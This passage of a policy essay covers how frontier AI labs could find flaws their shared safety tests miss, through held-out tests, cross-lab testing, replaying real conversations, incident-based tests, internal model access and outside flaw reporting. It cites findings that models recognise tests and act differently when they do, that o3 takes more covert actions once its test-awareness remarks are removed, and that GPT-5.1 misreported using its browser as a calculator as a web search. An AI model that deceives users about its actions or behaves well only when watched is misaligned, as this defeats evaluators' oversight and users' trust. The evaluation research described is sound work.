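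If labs often shared flaws that common tests missed, and those flaws regularly caused visible harm, some would probably have come to light by now. The absence of a complete case is therefore some evidence against frequent and obvious failures of this kind. It is much weaker evidence against flaws that are rare or that produce plausible answers, since OpenSSL's users also went two years without learning of its flaw.

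## Keeping common tests while adding independent ways to find flaws

Common tests can lead every lab to miss the same flaws, but they also serve purposes that private tests serve poorly. Most proposals for detecting flaws more independently would therefore keep a common suite and add other methods.

### What common tests do well

A common test makes results comparable. If two labs measure deception in different ways, nobody can tell which model deceives more. Even small differences in method can spoil a comparison. OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic, from Claude 4 onwards, ran all 500, so the two companies' scores were not directly comparable.

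A common suite also holds weak labs to a known standard. A company with few safety staff can run tests that it could not have designed, and its customers can see whether the model passed. Pooling also saves money, because expertise is scarce. If each unpublished software vulnerability costs $50,000 to $100,000, five labs that each built a cyberattack test with ten vulnerabilities would spend $2.5 million to $5 million in total, five times the cost of building one test together.

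When someone repairs a defect in a common suite, every lab benefits. Golchin and Wetter could discover how many of AdvBench's harmful requests were near-duplicates because the collection was public. A similar defect in a private test might last for years, since only one team looks at it. Regulators also need common tests, because an official who blocks one company's model and clears another's has to show that both were given the same test.

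A standard can set the process for outside audits and leave the choice of methods to the auditor, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would see confidential information and set their own criteria rather than accept the company's. Of the proposal's four levels of assurance, the lowest matches the best current practice. The highest, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. That would also hurt detection, because labs would run the listed tests and stop looking for other flaws.

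### The pull of law

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires labs to run state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks and to use methods that make it harder for a model to underperform on purpose. The code does not specify which tests to use, so a lab could comply by using an unusual one. But a lab can more easily show that its work is state of the art if it uses the same tests as its rivals.

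*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so a gap in the government's methods would affect every lab. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, whose methods might have different gaps. That advantage would shrink if all the companies chose the most lenient organisation, or if the regulator gave every organisation the same checklist.

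The Trump administration's accord with AI companies is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes, but it may have a similar effect. According to CNA, the companies that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Six companies that all need an auditor within four weeks may well choose from the same few firms.

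Legislation can also come before the methods it depends on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI blueprint for a federal framework and finds that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress required such tests now, labs would probably all adopt whichever ones were ready.

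### Tests that developers have not seen

The owner of a held-out test keeps it away from developers and training data, so no lab can train on the questions or tune a fix to them. The owner runs the test on each new model and reports the score. This guards against the problem Chen and colleagues saw when their AI agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and made almost no progress on two others.

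Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal for official tests of this kind. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up standardised tests, some of them classified, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The tests would cover scheming and loss of control, among other dangers. Labs would be unable to train on the classified tests, but any scenario the department left out would still be missing from every lab's results.

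Keeping a test private also doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The model correctly identified 98.9% of the transcripts from one of OpenAI's private tests and 99.5% from another, compared with 99.9% and 100% for two public tests. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. All four tests measured ability, but a private safety test with an obvious format would have the same weakness.

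Held-out tests take ongoing work to maintain. A tester who runs one on a company's servers reveals the questions to that company unless the two sides take special precautions, so the owner has to keep writing new questions. Outsiders also can't check a hidden test for duplicates or bad grading.

### Rival labs as testers

A lab that tests a rival's model brings scenarios and graders that it developed for its own models. Finding flaws then depends less on what the rival's staff expect to go wrong, and less on a judge model from the same family as the model under test. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic supports this, since the two companies' test suites gave opposite impressions of which company's models refused too much.

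Labs could make such exchanges routine. If five labs each tested every rival's model, each round of releases would need 20 tests. They could instead form a ring, with each lab testing one other lab's model and the partners changing every round. That would need only five tests, and every model would still go through a second suite. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could assign the partners and publish the results, to prevent labs from agreeing to go easy on each other.

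The obstacles are mainly commercial. For the arrangement to be useful before release, a company would have to show its next product to a competitor. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even independent evaluators might unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. A rival's employees would have a reason to do it deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly dropped their plan for a second exchange in 2026.

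### Replaying real conversations

In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. AI graders check the new replies for known kinds of misconduct, and an automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic to check its forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

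The method reduces two common causes of missed flaws. Users supply the situations, so coverage depends less on what a test designer thought of. The situations also look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The audit would also have revealed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. The model used its web browser as a calculator but told the user it was searching. This is the only new kind of misconduct that OpenAI knows of in that traffic. But the behaviour was fairly common, and one success gives little idea of how well the audit would detect something rarer.

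Some forecasts were much worse. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would do calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real service, and have since changed the software. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misconduct would stay as common as before. They were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the eleven kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a lab most needs to know about.

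OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also still relies on AI graders, which often read the model's written reasoning to detect deception. It would therefore miss any flaw the graders cannot detect, however realistic the conversations were.

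Most of the work of building the simulation is done once, and a lab can then reuse the conversations and graders. Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on tools, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding work. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

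Outsiders can't easily copy the method, because labs generally can't share private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat of OpenAI models' misconduct were within a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for kinds of misconduct related to agents' work, which the old conversations hardly include.

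Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to test 15 models from four labs. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This was surprising because WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary chats, while Petri stages elaborate invented situations. Ordinary chats may reveal something about a model's more serious tendencies. Or, as the researchers suggest, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as making up facts and complying too readily. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's other models.

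Two methods that look very different can therefore produce almost the same ranking. They might still find different flaws, because testers can agree on which of two models is worse without agreeing on what is wrong with it. To measure the benefit of a second method, researchers would have to compare the flaws each method finds instead of overall scores.

### Tests built from incidents

A lab can turn a past failure into a test and run it on every new model. Because the scenario comes from something that really went wrong, it depends less on the designer's imagination. The UK institute did this with its test of GPT-6 Astra.

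Incidents can also show which groups of people testers overlooked. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) sorts documented harms from 2017 to 2026 by the age of the people affected. Williams and Scurrell argue that in-house red teams consist mostly of adults with technical jobs, who test for the failures they can imagine from their own position. A security researcher may recognise a prompt as manipulation when a child would take it for friendly conversation. If every lab recruits the same sort of tester, they may all miss the same harms.

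Williams and Scurrell propose a test plan for users at six stages of life. For teenagers, it includes checking how a system responds to a user in distress and how hard users find it to stop using the system. The evidence for the plan comes from past incidents and psychology research, not from a trial of whether it finds more flaws. Testing for slow harms such as emotional dependence would also take months of observation, which few release schedules allow.

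Past failures can be a poor guide to the next model's behaviour. OpenAI regularly tests new models on real prompts that made earlier ones misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The old prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as many as guessing would, while replay predicted it in twelve. A test built from an incident is still an easy way to check whether an old flaw has returned, but a lab needs other methods to find new ones.

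### Looking inside the model

If models behave well because they recognise tests, more behavioural tests may not help. Researchers can instead examine or steer a model's internal activity (its activations). This could reveal a tendency that training has suppressed in the model's answers but not removed.

Apollo Research gives examples of what such access adds. Anthropic's tools found signs of unstated test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Deleting remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outsider who could only send prompts and read answers could not have done either experiment.

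These results are stronger evidence that behavioural tests can mislead than that internal examination finds new flaws. The closest result to a discovery was that some kinds of misconduct increased when Anthropic weakened Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research would benefit from the access it recommends, because it also tests models for labs.

Apollo Research asks for access to a model's full reasoning, its activations and versions with fewer safeguards, and for the ability to retrain it. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, if the lab can do so in its own tests. The EU code requires only "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only use the model and see minimal information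 about it. The middle level adds limited access to its internal workings, and the highest gives full access along with comprehensive information about training and safeguards.

An evaluator with greater access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat a safeguard, and lab staff have to supervise the work when they are busiest with a release. Charnock and colleagues think that labs can manage most of these problems with secure facilities, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. The risks and extra work may still lead labs to give deep access to only one or two trusted organisations. Apollo Research reports that it has worked with all the frontier labs, so a gap in its methods could already affect several of them.

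### Reports from outsiders

Anyone who uses a model might notice a flaw in it. In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) argues that internal teams, however good, cannot cover every use of systems that about a billion people rely on. These teams probably don't include fluent speakers of every language the models handle, or enough doctors and lawyers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument for outside evaluation and adds that outsiders have fewer commercial ties to developers.

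*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) reports that researchers who find a flaw often keep it to themselves or tell only one company. It summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, rewards for finding flaws, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. Software companies already do much of this for security bugs; Google, for example, paid researchers $12 million in a single year.

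*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and recipients did not normally share reports, so someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five labs' models had to report it five times. The researchers built a form that can send one report to several developers and public databases. This is a rare kind of standardisation that speeds up sharing without making people search for flaws in the same way.

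Researchers still have only patchy legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, introduced a voluntary framework for AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). But *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of the ten state bills it examined protects people who use AI models to look for security holes.

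Open reporting can also overwhelm the people who read the reports. Apple limited the number of bug reports after a flood of poor ones written by AI. An Italian start-up then found a serious flaw in macOS with ChatGPT's help but could not report it, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*.

Outsiders may also be searching in more similar ways, because many now use AI. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023. An increase in total reports could explain this even if everyone searched at random, because four times as many reports would create about 16 times as many pairs that could match. Anthropic has also seen AI models rediscover the same bugs more often as they improve, but better searchers would overlap more even if their methods were no more alike, since each finds a larger share of the bugs.

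### How to divide the effort

When two methods are about equally effective, Littlewood and colleagues' rule favours running each once. In the example of the thousand flaws, a second method can be worth adding even if it is much weaker. Two runs of the familiar method would leave 90 flaws undiscovered, while one run of each method would leave 72.

Combining the strongest method with another finds more flaws than running the strongest twice only if the other method is better at finding some kinds of flaw. Suppose a new method is better than both the familiar and the unfamiliar method at finding every kind of flaw, and misses only 5% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Two runs of it would leave about 6 flaws. Replacing one of those runs with the familiar method would leave about 23, and replacing it with the unfamiliar one would leave about 29. This comparison assumes that all runs cost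 the same and that a second run has a fresh chance of finding what the first missed.

The best division also depends on which flaws a lab worries about. Replay suits faults that appear in everyday use. For a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a second million would raise the chance of seeing it only from about 10% to 18%, so the money may be better spent on a red team that tries to provoke it. Labs could compare methods by planting known flaws in trial models and recording who finds them, as the railway experimenters did with software faults, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

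### When every lab adopts the same remedy

Any of these methods could become a new common cause if all the labs used the same version of it.

| Method | What the labs might all come to share | What they could keep different |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | One owner's scenarios and grader | Several owners who write tests separately |
| Testing by rivals | Scenarios copied from a partner | Each lab's own suite, with changing partners |
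| Replay | One public set of conversations, one grader | Each lab's own recent conversations |
| Tests from incidents | The same list of past accidents | New settings and variations on each accident |
| Internal examination | One evaluator, one set of tools | Different teams and techniques |
| Outside reports | The AI models that people search with | People's professions, languages and ages |

Labs can all adopt replay without running the same tests. Each company has its own users, so its conversations would differ from its rivals' even if they all used identical software. Labs would lose this advantage if they all replayed conversations from WildChat instead, and they would lose part of it if they used the same grader. Many WildChat conversations are also short, with no more than two user messages in about two-thirds of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled.

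### Who would pay for a different test

Labs have a weak incentive to pay for unusual tests because much of the benefit goes to their rivals. Suppose a new method costs $6 million a year and prevents $2 million of harm to each of five labs, if the lab using it shares its fixes. The five labs would avoid $10 million of harm in total, but a lab that paid for the method alone would lose $4 million. Sharing fixes makes each discovery more valuable to the industry, but it also gives each lab a reason to wait for another lab to make it.

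A lab also takes a risk by departing from common practice. If it runs the standard suite and misses a flaw, it can point out that everyone else missed it too, but it loses that excuse if it replaced a standard test with an unusual one. Finding a serious flaw just before a release may also force a lab to postpone while its competitors go ahead.

One solution would be a common fund for testing methods the labs don't already use. The labs could contribute according to their revenue, and an independent body could choose the projects. The fund would need to support several teams, since a single large institute would again give everyone the same blind spots. It could also pay rewards for flaws that all the standard tests had missed, because rewarding every flaw would mostly encourage people to find easy ones.

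Funding also affects independence, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that contracts follow standard terms so companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies. Governments could help by making audits a condition of public contracts. But if governments accept any certificate, labs will tend to buy the cheapest one, so governments would also have to ask what the auditor did that the lab's own tests had not.

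### Whether secrecy keeps labs independent

Labs can help keep their tests independent by keeping the scenarios secret, so that other labs can't copy them and other labs' models can't train on them. But secrecy prevents only the overlap that comes from copying, and separate teams still tend to miss the same hard flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each made the mistake of letting graders see their models' reasoning, and neither learned it from the other.

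Keeping results secret is much harder to justify, because it delays fixes and lets a company publish only its favourable findings. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a developer withheld or softened bad results. Secrecy also hides gaps in testing. If no lab tests for a certain harm and none publishes a list of what it tests, each may assume that someone else does.

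Labs could get most of the benefit of both shared and independent testing by testing separately, recording what they find and only then exchanging results. They could also use the overlap between their lists to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many flaws they had all missed. Labs could publish the types of flaw they look for while keeping the individual prompts private, and auditors could give full reports to regulators and a shortened version to the public.

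Dangerous details need more care. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warns developers before it publishes serious security vulnerabilities but remains free to publish research on other flaws. The period of secrecy may have to become shorter as AI improves. For serious software bugs that it reports from January 2027 onward, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before making them public, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company no longer expects such bugs to stay private for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find them.
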